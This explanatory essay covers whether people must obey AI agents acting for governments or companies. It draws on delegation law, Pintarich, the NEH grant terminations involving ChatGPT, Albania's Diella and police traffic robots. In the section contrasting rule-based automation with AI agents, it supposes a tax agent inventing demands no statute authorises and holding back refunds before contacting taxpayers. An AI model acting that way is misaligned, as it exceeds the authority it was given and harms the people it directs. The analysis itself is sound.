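# Whether people must obey AI agents acting for a government or a company

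## What AI agents now tell people to do, and what "must obey" means

Governments and companies increasingly use software to deal with the public. It calculates tax bills, grants or refuses benefits, answers complaints and assigns shifts to delivery drivers. Much of this predates modern AI, but in the past few years governments and companies have given some of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on its own, for example by sending messages or changing records. The public body or company for which an agent acts is its principal, the word lawyers use for the person a human agent represents.

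If a person must do as an AI agent directs, the reason is normally a power held by the government or company it acts for. A tax authority may demand payment because a statute gives it that power, and a company may hold customers to a contract they signed. It is harder to say whether that power extends to an instruction an agent sends to someone's phone. The answer depends on administrative law, contract law, and an old argument in political philosophy about why anyone should obey the state.

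Three cases come up often. A robot at a road junction signals drivers to stop, as robots have begun to do in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. A tax or benefits office sends a software-produced letter with a sum to pay and a due date. A company's customer service agent handles refunds, bookings and locked accounts. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong answer to a passenger.

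### Information, instructions and determinations

An AI agent may send a person information, an instruction or a determination. Information describes a situation. An instruction directs a person to do or stop doing something. A determination is an official decision that fixes a person's rights or debts, such as a tax assessment or a benefit refusal.

One way to tell information, instructions and determinations apart is to imagine that the message was never sent. If it was only information, the person's duties would be the same. If it was a valid instruction, the person would have one duty fewer. For example, a driver may drive on if nobody signals them to stop. If it was a determination, the person's legal position would be different, even if nobody had asked them to do anything. For example, someone whose benefit claim is refused has nothing to obey but is worse off.

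GOV.UK Chat, an AI chatbot that the UK government launched in its phone app in May 2026, only gives information. The Government Digital Service says in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that it answers from official guidance and "does not attempt to provide advice". The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tested the chatbot that month and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot correctly answered that people need to register once their savings income passes £10,000. That requirement comes from the tax authority's rules and applies equally to people who have never used the app.

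Information of this kind does not bind anyone, and it may not protect people who rely on it. When LITRG asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot replied that no capital gains tax would arise, although tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. A taxpayer who relied on the answer could have ended up owing tax, and LITRG warned that taxpayers remain responsible for complying. In the United States, Cohn (2026) similarly reported in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that incorrect answers from the tax agency's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns.

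The wording of a message is a poor guide to which kind it is. LITRG also asked the chatbot whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to return a winter fuel payment, which the government claws back from people whose total income is above £35,000. The answer began with "No". To a reader who stopped there, it would look like a ruling on the case, but the chatbot knew nothing about the person's other income and had no power to rule on anything. Conversely, a polite reminder may carry a legal deadline. A single tax letter often contains all three kinds of message, with an assessment of the debt, a direction to pay by a certain day and a paragraph on how to appeal.

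### Three senses of "must"

In the legal sense, a person must do something when a law or contract obliges them to and they face a sanction if they do not, such as a fine, interest on a debt or the loss of a job. In most countries a driver who ignores a police officer's signal to stop commits an offence. A rule must also give the police officer or the tax office the power to issue the instruction, because a threat of harm alone, such as a mugger's, does not create a legal obligation.

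In the moral sense, "must obey" refers to what philosophers call a duty to obey, which is a reason to comply because someone with authority gave the instruction, whatever its merits. Legitimate authority is a right to direct others that gives them this duty. A driver who brakes at a robot's signal because a child is crossing has a moral reason to brake, but would have the same reason if the robot were not there. The duty to obey makes a difference only when the driver can see that the road is empty and thinks the signal is pointless, but ought to stop anyway.

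A person can face practical compulsion without any legal or moral duty to obey. Suppose a company's system locks an account until the customer uploads a photograph of a passport. Perhaps no law requires the customer to send one, and the customer may think the demand absurd, but they can't get their money without complying. Software makes this kind of pressure easier to apply, because the same system can issue a demand and carry out the consequence within seconds, where a clerk might once have needed a colleague's signature or a court order. A benefits office that suspends payments while it waits for documents may also get them before anyone has asked whether it was entitled to them.

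An instruction often binds people in one of these three senses but not another. A robot at a deserted junction may have legal authority but no way to stop anyone. A company may leave a customer no choice by locking their account, even though it had no right to do so. In both cases, whether the person has a moral duty to obey is a separate question.

### How far governments have gone

Nearly all governments in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted AI in some form. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, whose members work on the subject for their own governments, wrote in *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) that a shift is under way from tools that answer questions to systems that act. The published figures mostly cover the question-answering tools.

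US federal agencies list their AI "use cases", meaning applications of AI to a particular task, in an inventory, and the Office of Management and Budget published the latest one on 14 April 2026. Global Government Forum, in *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), reported 3,611 entries for 2025, up from 1,757 for 2024. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 entries. The think tank Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), put the rise at 69%, which implies a larger total for 2024, and attributed part of the growth to clearer reporting rules. An entry may be a tool that summarises documents or one that helps to process benefit claims, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people receive instructions from software.

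In the same inventory, agencies classed 445 of the 2025 entries as "high-impact", which means that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Agencies must give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for these systems, but Brookings found that they had left out some of the required information for more than 85% of those in use. The definition leaves room for judgement. Agencies moved 32 systems out of the stricter category between 2024 and 2025, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, they said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. An official who nearly always follows a system's recommendation could say the same.

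The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The 126 included 77 that the agency was still developing. The count was too low because the IRS had left out several contracted tools that help to build criminal cases. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

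The IRS first brought in AI agents in November 2025, when it began to roll out Agentforce, a Salesforce product, in its legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices. Axios, in *IRS deploys AI agents*, reported that staff would use it for tasks such as searching files and summarising cases. A Salesforce executive, Paul Tatum, told Axios that the agents are not "allowed to make final decisions" or to pay out money. This is a supplier's description of its own product, and agents can still influence decisions that staff make. An appeals officer who reads only the agent's summary of a case bases the final decision on what the agent included. In November 2026 the agency was also piloting an agentic tool to help staff with possible fraud cases, as Bracken (2026) reported in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*.

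Assurances like Tatum's depend on having enough people to make the decisions. The IRS workforce fell from 100,000 to about 75,000 during 2025. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

In the United Kingdom, 70% of the government bodies that answered a 2024 National Audit Office survey were piloting or planning to use AI. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cited that figure in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) and gave examples of software that affects people without contacting them. The Home Office has used a tool that assigned risk ratings to visa applications, and the Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to decide which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to investigate. Systems that talk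 to the public are newer. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions from over 7,800 people in the weeks after its quiet release on 26 March 2026. Two earlier pilots had drawn 26,000 questions from more than 10,000 users.

The British government also wants agents that carry out tasks for people. According to its press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, a government-built agent could change the address on a digital driving licence or register someone with a new doctor, with a possible national rollout from late 2027. Anthropic, the American AI company, is helping to build a GOV.UK assistant that will start with employment. Such an agent would act for the citizen but be built by the state, so if it tells a jobseeker to apply for a vacancy, the jobseeker may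 reasonably wonder whether that is a suggestion or a condition set by the benefits office.

Elsewhere, officials have been more cautious about letting agents deal with the public. The US portal America.gov went live in September 2026 and draws on more than 29,000 official sources. People can upload a letter from a federal agency and ask questions about it, but the portal cannot submit applications or process forms, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). In Australia, Jonathon Thorpe, a deputy head of the benefits agency Services Australia, said he saw agents working behind staff, not in front of them, according to Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026). Thorpe expects citizens' own agents to deal with government agents one day, but said there is not yet a reliable way to prove whom an agent represents.

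These figures come mainly from three English-speaking countries and rely heavily on what agencies choose to report. They suggest that the government chatbots that answer the public directly only give information, while the software that feeds into determinations mostly works where the public doesn't see it. Most binding letters and penalties probably still come from older kinds of automation.

### Rule-based automation and AI agents

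Lawyers commonly use "automated decision" for any decision that software makes, whether or not the software is AI, and call it fully automated if no human considers the case before the decision takes effect. Sales also treats automated decision-making as a broader category than AI. A simple example is a decision tree, a fixed series of questions leading to an outcome. Sales reserves "AI" for self-directed systems that learn and adapt, and that may produce answers their programmers did not foresee.

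Suppose a tax office programs its system to send letter 14 and add a penalty of 100 to the account if no return has arrived by 31 January. An official chooses the date, the sum and the wording before any letter goes out, and a lawyer can compare all three with the statute. If the rule is unlawful, it is unlawful for everyone who received the letter, so the mistake is large, but it is also easier to find and to undo for everyone at once.

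Now suppose the tax office gives an AI agent the goal of bringing in overdue returns, along with access to tax records, email and a phone line. The agent can choose its wording, so that one taxpayer gets a friendly reminder and another gets something that reads like a final demand. It can choose its steps, perhaps holding back a refund before it contacts the taxpayer. Sometimes it can also choose its demands, such as six months of bank statements or a 48-hour deadline, when no statute mentions either. Somebody at the tax office set the goal, but nobody there decided to ask for the bank statements. This fits the OECD working group's general description of such systems, in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step.

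The difference matters legally because a lawyer can ask once whether the office had the power to adopt the letter 14 rule, and the answer will hold for every letter. With the agent, the lawyer has to ask again for each message, because each may demand something new. The agent's output is also harder to explain. As Brookings noted, administrators can trace an unexpected result from an ordinary database query step by step, but the reasons behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to reproduce. Sales counts consistency among the main attractions of automation, since software can apply the same rule to every case, but an agent that adapts its approach to each person is less consistent.

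AI agents do not always differ clearly from older automated systems. A government or company can restrict an agent to approved templates and fixed sums, which leaves the person who gets the letter in much the same position as with an older system. Older systems can also be opaque, because some of the causes of opacity that Sales lists, such as companies keeping their code secret and most people being unable to read it, apply to a decision tree as much as to a neural network.

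Recipients also usually can't see which kind of software is involved. The Australian Taxation Office issued more than 84,000 director penalty notices in the 2024–25 financial year, about 230 a day. These notices can make company directors personally liable for their company's unpaid tax or pension contributions. After a tax specialist questioned how the office could send so many, it denied using AI to make compliance decisions or determine what taxpayers owe, as Santhebennur (2026) reported in *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*. A senior tax official, Jeremy Hirschhorn, had meanwhile told a parliamentary committee that the office has used "what would be described as AI for decades", though separately from the data matching that the committee was asking about. A director who receives a notice has little way of checking either statement.

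### What to ask about an instruction

Suppose an AI agent texts a benefits claimant that their payments will stop unless they upload three months of bank statements by Friday. The first question is who has the power to ask for the statements and to stop the payments. A public body's power should be set out in a statute, which may give it to a particular official, while a company's is usually set out in a contract.

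The next question is whether that power passed to the software. Delegated authority is power that belongs to the principal but that someone or something else is allowed to exercise for it. A department may have the right to demand bank statements but no right to let an agent decide who must send them.

The claimant also needs to know how to check the message, because fraudsters send texts that look like this one. If the message is genuine but wrong, the claimant needs contestability, which is the practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. A form that only the same agent reads would offer little contestability.

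The remaining question is what happens if the claimant refuses. The claimant may face no consequences, a fine, or months without income. Being right about the earlier questions does not remove the risk, because many legal systems have a presumption of validity, which means that an official act counts as lawful until a court or tribunal sets it aside. A claimant who ignores the message, sure that the software had no power to stop the payments, may still have to appeal to get the money back.

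## How a legal power passes from an official to software

To find out whether a benefits office's power to demand bank statements has passed to its AI agent, a claimant has to trace that power from the statute that created it to whoever used it.

### From the statute to the person who acts

A statute usually gives a power to the holder of a particular office, such as a minister, a tax commissioner or the head of an agency. No office-holder can deal with every case, so other people have to use the power too, but the office-holder may let them do so only if the law allows it. Some statutes expressly permit delegation. In other cases judges conclude that the legislature must have intended to permit it. Someone who receives a delegated power needs further permission to pass it on, and the power may come with limits, such as a maximum sum.

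The Australian rules on tax interest are a typical example, and *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington, 2018) sets out each step. A 1953 Act lets the Commissioner of Taxation remit, or cancel, some or all of the interest on late tax. The Commissioner delegated that power to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and a Deputy Commissioner authorised an officer in Hobart to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. A letter to a taxpayer could therefore be lawful even if the person named on it had never seen the file.

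If a link in the chain of delegation is missing, the act has no legal force, however sensible it was. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager in London suspended dockers who refused to work the way their employers wanted. The disciplinary power belonged to the local dock labour board, which had no right to hand it to the manager, so the English Court of Appeal declared the suspensions void. The dockers won without having to show they had been right to refuse the work.

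They had to go to court, though, and most people who receive an invalid order must do the same because of the presumption of validity. These people also have to find out who made the order, which they cannot tell from a letter with a printed signature.

### Can software act as the minister?

British government departments rely on a more generous rule. During the Second World War, the government requisitioned a food factory owned by the company Carltona. The Commissioners of Works held the power to do this, but they never met, and the Minister of Works carried out their functions. A senior civil servant had signed the requisition letter, and the company argued that nobody with the power had considered its case.

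In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that a decision an official makes for a minister is, in law, the minister's own decision. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform in person, that Parliament knows this when it gives them more, and that the minister answers to Parliament for what officials do. Under this rule, known as the Carltona principle, a department doesn't need a document transferring the power to the official.

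The Carltona principle has limits. Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, was imprisoned for twice trying to escape from detention without trial in the 1970s. The detention order required a decision by the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, but a junior minister had considered the case. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to consider it personally, given the wording of the law and the seriousness of detaining someone without trial. The order was therefore invalid, so Adams had not been in lawful custody, and the court quashed his convictions. The principle also gives little help to local councils. The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council act through a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, a list that does not include software.

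Whether the principle can cover software is unsettled. The argument in favour is that both of Lord Greene's reasons still apply. A department has far more cases than its officials can handle, and a minister can answer to Parliament for a computer system as well as for a civil servant. A department can also argue that software is only a tool, like a pocket calculator, and that the official who set it up made the decision.

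The argument against extending Carltona to software is that the case was about officials. A minister can choose a civil servant of suitable experience, ask for an explanation and discipline them if the explanation is poor. None of this works in the same way with software. Parliament has also passed statutes that expressly allow computers to make certain decisions, which suggests that Carltona did not already cover them, although legislatures often pass clauses just to remove doubt.

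The tool argument is convincing for fixed rules such as the letter 14 penalty, but much less so for an AI agent that chooses its own demands. *Adams* also suggests that courts will be less willing to accept a stand-in for the official when the consequences are serious. A department that let an agent cut off someone's only income would have a weaker case than one that let it send reminders.

### Statutes that let computers decide

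Legislatures can avoid argument over whether software may exercise an official's power by saying in a statute that a computer may decide. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 does this for benefits. It allows any decision, determination or assessment that falls to the Secretary of State under the listed benefit laws to be made by an official or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section does not limit the kind of decision or the kind of computer. It requires only that an official be responsible for the computer's operation, not that the official look at any particular case.

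Section 2 would apply less clearly to the claimant's text message. A refusal of benefit is plainly a decision, but a request for bank statements may be only a step towards one. A department that wanted an agent to make such requests might therefore need a different legal basis. The phrase about responsibility also raises a problem that Parliament probably did not consider in 1998. An official responsible for running a program that applies fixed rules can know roughly what it will do, but an official responsible for an AI agent may learn about a demand only when a claimant complains.

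Australia uses deeming provisions, which are statutory clauses that treat a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats each one as the department head's own. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cited a 2017 count of 29 provisions across 11 federal agencies that let computers decide on behalf of an official. These provisions cover decisions on matters including immigration, health and veterans' affairs.

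A deeming provision settles whose decision it is but does not make the decision correct. It can even make a mistake harder to undo, because an output nobody wanted still counts as the official's decision. The Migration Act 1958, whose deeming provision covers a wide range of acts, partly addresses this problem in a companion section that lets the minister replace certain computer decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant.

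German law is stricter. Since 2017, Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a *Verwaltungsakt*, an official ruling or order with direct legal effect on someone, only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to impose a fine. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether the conditions are met at all, as when examiners grade a candidate.

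Under section 35a, software may work out a fee from a fixed scale but may not decide whether it would be fair to waive the fee. The section would also bar software from using the Australian power to cancel tax interest, because that power depends on whether an official thinks cancellation would be "fair and reasonable". An AI agent that chooses which claimants must send documents is also exercising discretion, so section 35a would not let it issue such binding orders on its own. German tax and social security laws have their own rules, which allow fully automated assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

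Section 35a also applies only when the process is automatic from start to finish. If an official approves each order, the authority can use software for every step before the approval. The protection then depends on how carefully the official reviews each order, and an official who approves hundreds a day may add little scrutiny.

Legislatures sometimes authorise software to use an official's power only after someone has challenged its use. In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), a British tax tribunal cancelled a penalty because the law required an officer to impose it and a computer had done so. After a series of such arguments, Parliament passed section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which allows the tax authority to do by computer what the tax laws tell an officer to do. The section is treated as having always been in force, so most taxpayers with a similar complaint could no longer rely on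 this argument.

### A letter that nobody had decided to send

*Pintarich* involved no deeming provision, so the judges had to determine whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Joseph Pintarich had not filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 on time. By November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

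Pintarich and Celantano spoke by phone in early December and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Pintarich recalled hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Celantano wrote in a note of the call that the office wanted the tax itself paid in full while it considered the interest. Pintarich asked for the arrangement in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

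Celantano keyed some details into one of the office's hundreds of templates for bulk letters. The system generated the letter and sent it from another location on 8 December, before Celantano had read it. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. This was only about A$17,000 more than the tax alone, so the office seemed to be giving up nearly all the interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time.

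A few weeks later Celantano told the accountant that he was still reviewing the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to cancel most of it and asked for another A$344,604.90 within 14 days. It later wrote that the December letter had gone out in error, and in May 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest in December 2014 and could not use it again.

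All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. Pintarich nevertheless lost by two to one. Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich could pay but not about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not cancel more than A$75,000. The letter was therefore not a decision to cancel the interest. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

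Kerr disagreed and thought a court should ask whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed and sent it without noticing a typing error, the office could not have disowned it, and Kerr saw no difference between a typist's error and one produced by a template. Likewise, a court order is still an order when its wording is not what the judge intended. Kerr also thought it artificial for the office to stand by the payment date in the letter while disowning the rest. But he accepted that some acts would fail his test. He gave the example of a dog catcher who issues a tax demand, which people may safely ignore because the sender so obviously has no such power.

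Much of the disagreement was about how common such cases would become. Kerr wrote that automated systems already made bulk decisions for several Australian departments, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". Huggins agreed, and regretted that the High Court, Australia's highest court, had refused in October 2018 to hear a further appeal. Kerr's dissent now looks stronger on this point than the majority judgment, because departments now have tools that write letters as well as fill in templates.

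### What the same rule does to a demand

The majority's rule helped the tax office because the letter was a concession. The same rule should help a person who receives a demand. Suppose a statute lets an official impose a penalty if satisfied that a taxpayer was careless, and software sends out a penalty notice without any official considering the case. Sending the notice is an outward act, but nobody has reached a conclusion, so by the majority's reasoning there is no penalty unless a deeming provision treats the software's act as the official's decision.

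In practice, a rule that ignores decisions made without human thought tends to leave people with their debts and take away their concessions, because many debts arise without a decision. Interest on late tax comes from the statute, so Pintarich owed it whether or not an official had considered his case, but cancelling it required a decision.

The rule is also easier for the office to use than for the people it writes to. The tax office called its own officer as a witness to show that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. Someone who receives a penalty notice has no such witness and may not even know which team sent it. Courts also tend to presume that officials took the proper steps before they acted, which Huggins discusses as the presumption of regularity. The majority expected evidence from anyone who wanted to show that a letter did not reflect a real decision, and the office nearly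 always holds that evidence.

Kerr's approach also has a drawback. If a letter counts as a decision because it looks like one, so does a mistaken demand, and the recipient has to challenge it instead of throwing it away. Kerr noted that many flawed decisions have practical effect until a court sets them aside. But the recipient can tell from the letter where they stand, which they couldn't do if its status depended on what an unknown official was thinking. This seems the better rule for automated letters, especially if the law also makes it easy to correct mistakes that harm the recipient.

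Neither approach settles what happens when an AI agent acts alone. Kerr relied on the fact that Celantano had full authority to cancel the interest. If an agent offered a taxpayer a discount that no official had approved, the majority would find no decision. Kerr would presumably ask whether the office normally let the agent make such offers. If it did, the taxpayer would have a good argument that the office had made the offer, though a court would still need a legal basis for letting software make it.

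### Does an order need an author?

*Pintarich* raises an older question about whether an order must express what somebody wants. John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal theorist, thought it must. He defined a command as the expression of a wish by someone able and willing to harm those who ignore it. On this view, a demand that no official wanted is not a command, even if it is perfectly worded and arrives on official paper.

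Karl Olivecrona, a Swedish legal philosopher, argued in *Law as Fact* (1939) that a statute does not express the wish of any one person, because members of a parliament often vote for statutes whose details they do not know. He called legal rules "independent imperatives" because they work as orders even though nobody in particular is giving them. If that is true of statutes, it is hard to see why every tax demand must express the thoughts of a particular clerk.

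The comparison with a parliament that passes a bill unread is limited. The parliament still followed a procedure that everyone accepts as the way to make law, and its members could have read the text. When an AI agent invents a 48-hour deadline, there may have been no such procedure. Whether someone had the exact content in mind seems to matter less than whether someone with the power adopted it, or adopted the process that produced it and accepted responsibility for the results.

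The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set a less demanding condition in the essay *Authority, Law and Morality* (1985). To be binding, a directive must be, or at least be presented as, "someone's view of how its subjects ought to behave". An agent's message can meet this condition because it is presented as the tax office's view, even if nobody there holds it. This is close to Kerr's position. However, Raz considered the condition only one of those required for authority, and whether people have a moral reason to obey software is a separate question.

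### Grants cancelled with the help of a chatbot

The officer in *Pintarich* had the authority to decide but had not done so, whereas in an American case people without authority made the decisions. Congress gave the chairperson of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books and exhibitions, the power to award grants with advice from a council of experts. In April 2025, more than 1,400 NEH grant recipients received notices ending their grants, which were worth over $100 million. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), a judgment of the federal court in New York, describes how this happened.

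President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) first rated the agency's grants for any connection to DEI. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that the president had created by executive order to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or awarded grants before. For grants that the staff had rated as unconnected to DEI, Fox pasted short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and answer in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

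Many of the answers were strange. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, but no for a project for veterans and other people in West Texas to discuss war literature. Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to end. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

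Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. McDonald asked for some grants to be spared, but wrote to Fox that "it's your decision", and the two men rejected the request. Fox then sent the notices from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version gave McDonald's address for urgent questions.

McMahon held that the terminations had no legal effect. Congress had given power over the grants to the chairperson and none to DOGE. An executive order could not give DOGE that power, because a president can direct how officials use their existing powers but cannot create powers that Congress has withheld. McDonald's name on the notices did not make them valid, since it was there only to make DOGE's decision look like the chairperson's. As in *Adams*, the court looked at who had made the decision and not just at whose name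 was on the paper. McMahon also found that the terminations violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection.

The government also argued that nobody had sorted the grants by race, religion or sex. McMahon replied that the government could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT". Fox had copied the chatbot's answers word for word and had done nothing to stop it from sorting grants by race. McMahon held that when a government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official acts, they become the government's own classifications under the Constitution.

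The finding on authority would have been the same if Fox and Cavanaugh had sorted the grants by hand, although the press concentrated on the chatbot, as in Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). If the chairman had freely chosen to use ChatGPT and signed the list, the objection to DOGE's role would have disappeared. The free speech and equal protection objections would have remained, and the statute might still not have allowed the chairman to end so many grants for such reasons. The judgment does not forbid agencies to use AI. As a district court ruling, it can be appealed and does not bind other judges.

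The case also does not settle whether an American official could hand such a power to software. In *U.S. Telecom Association v FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an agency may normally delegate decisions to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has clearly allowed it. An AI agent does not fit easily into either group, because it works under the agency's direction but is often a private company's product and runs on that company's computers. An agency would be safer if a named official adopted each decision and could explain it.

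In *Pintarich*, the tax office was not bound by its computer's letter, but in the grants judgment the US government was held responsible for its chatbot's answers. The outcomes differ because Fox saw the chatbot's answers and used them, whereas Celantano never read the letter. Still, a rule that excuses an agency because its staff did not look at the output is awkward when agencies are automating more of their work, because it rewards them for not checking.

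### Albania's AI minister

In all of these cases a human being holds the office, and the question is how far its power can be passed on. But in September 2025, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that software would join the cabinet. The software, called Diella, had started that year as an assistant on the government's online services portal. Rama presented it as a minister that would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption. Diella addressed parliament that month as an animated figure on video, while the opposition protested that the appointment was unconstitutional.

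The legal arrangement was more modest than the announcement. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, which means they must be adult citizens. The president's decree made Rama, in addition to his duties as prime minister, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, rather than appointing Diella to an ordinary ministerial post. Rama therefore held the legal responsibility, although the software had a title.

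The decree did not give Diella any power to award contracts, so a binding award would still have to come from the public body making the purchase, under the procurement laws. If that body simply adopted Diella's ranking, a company that lost the contract would have to challenge the body's decision, much as the American grant recipients challenged the government and not ChatGPT.

A country could change its constitution to let software hold an office. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property and sign contracts, so it could in principle create another kind of artificial person. But a company acts through directors and employees, whom a court can question and punish. A minister also has to answer to parliament, and can resign or go to prison. Software can reply to a parliamentary question, but as far as anyone knows, being dismissed would not harm it. If software held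 the office alone, someone with a complaint about one of its orders would have nobody to hold responsible, unless the law also named a human to answer for it.

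## Orders given on the spot by robots and police machines

A driver at a junction has only a second or two to respond to an order, while someone who gets a letter from a tax office has time to ask who sent it and under what power. The law therefore has to settle in advance whose orders drivers must obey. It already requires them to obey one machine, the traffic light.

### Why people must stop at a red light

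In Great Britain the duty to stop comes from section 36 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, which makes it an offence for a driver to fail to comply with a traffic sign, including a traffic light. The sign must have the size, colour and type that regulations require, or special authorisation from ministers, and it must stand lawfully on or near the road. Courts presume that a sign meets these conditions unless the driver proves otherwise.

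People make all the legally important choices about a traffic light before any driver arrives. Parliament made the signal binding, ministers fixed what it looks like, and a local authority chose the junction. The light is red for everyone in the lane, whether they are late for work or on the way to hospital. In some cities software adjusts the timing to suit the traffic, but it doesn't choose who has to stop. If someone drives through a red light, a person or a court deals with the offence afterwards.

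A red light is an instruction, not just information about the traffic. But the duty is to obey a signal that Parliament has adopted, and putting a machine in the same place does not create that duty if no such statute covers the machine.

### The offence of disobeying an officer

Under section 35 of the same Act, a driver commits an offence by neglecting or refusing to stop, or to keep to a particular line of traffic, when a police constable regulating traffic directs them to. The section also covers cyclists, because it applies to anyone "driving or propelling a vehicle". Section 37 makes it an offence for pedestrians to walk on after a direction to stop.

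California's equivalent is section 2800 of its Vehicle Code, which makes it unlawful to wilfully disobey a lawful order from a uniformed peace officer, the state's term for police and similar officials. China's Road Traffic Safety Law requires drivers and pedestrians to follow four kinds of traffic signal, which are lights, signs, road markings and the directions of traffic police. If an officer is directing traffic at the scene, the officer's directions come first. A 2026 draft revision of the law, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法(修订草案)*, keeps these rules.

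| | Great Britain | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | A constable or traffic officer | A peace officer | A traffic police officer |
| In what role | Regulating traffic; a constable must be in uniform to stop pedestrians | In uniform, on duty under the Vehicle Code | Directing traffic at the scene |
| Whether it was lawful | A constable must be acting "in the execution of his duty" | The order must be lawful | Police must keep to their legal powers and procedures |
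| Whether the person knew | The driver "neglects or refuses" | The person acts wilfully | The rule on following directions does not mention knowledge |

The requirement of lawfulness protected a driver in *Hoffman v Thomas* (1974). An English court held that he had committed no offence by ignoring a constable who directed him into a traffic census, because the constable had no duty to direct drivers there. Parliament then gave the police that power expressly. Section 35 still contains it, along with a warning not to unreasonably delay people who don't want to answer the census questions.

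An officer's power can also go further than a traffic light's. In *Johnson v Phillips* (1975), a constable told a driver to reverse the wrong way along a one-way street to make room for ambulances. The court held that a constable may tell a driver to break a traffic rule if this is reasonably necessary to protect life or property. Legislatures have given this power to people because using it takes judgement about a particular emergency.

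### What a robot lacks

A police robot does not meet the requirement in the first row of the table in Britain, California or China. A British constable is a person who has made a formal declaration on taking office, and a traffic officer is an individual whom an authorised body has designated. Under California's Penal Code, only persons on its list are peace officers, and the list contains no machines. Chinese traffic police must wear a uniform and police insignia on duty and carry police identification, but wearing the uniform does not make a robot a member of the police.

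The other requirements are less clear-cut. A robot has no duty to execute, although a court could consider whether the police force that put it there was executing its own duty. The knowledge requirement could be hard to meet at a crowded crossing. If a loudspeaker orders "the man in black" to go back and three men in black are waiting, each may reasonably think the order is for someone else. That might be a defence under section 35, since people can hardly neglect a direction if they cannot tell it is addressed to them. It would rarely help a driver under section 36, which requires only that the driver failed to comply.

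A police force could answer that the robot is only equipment, like a whistle, and that the order comes from an officer. But if no constable chose to stop a particular cyclist, it is hard to say that a constable directed the cyclist to stop. The same difficulty arose in *Pintarich*, where the tax office's computer sent a letter that no official had decided to send.

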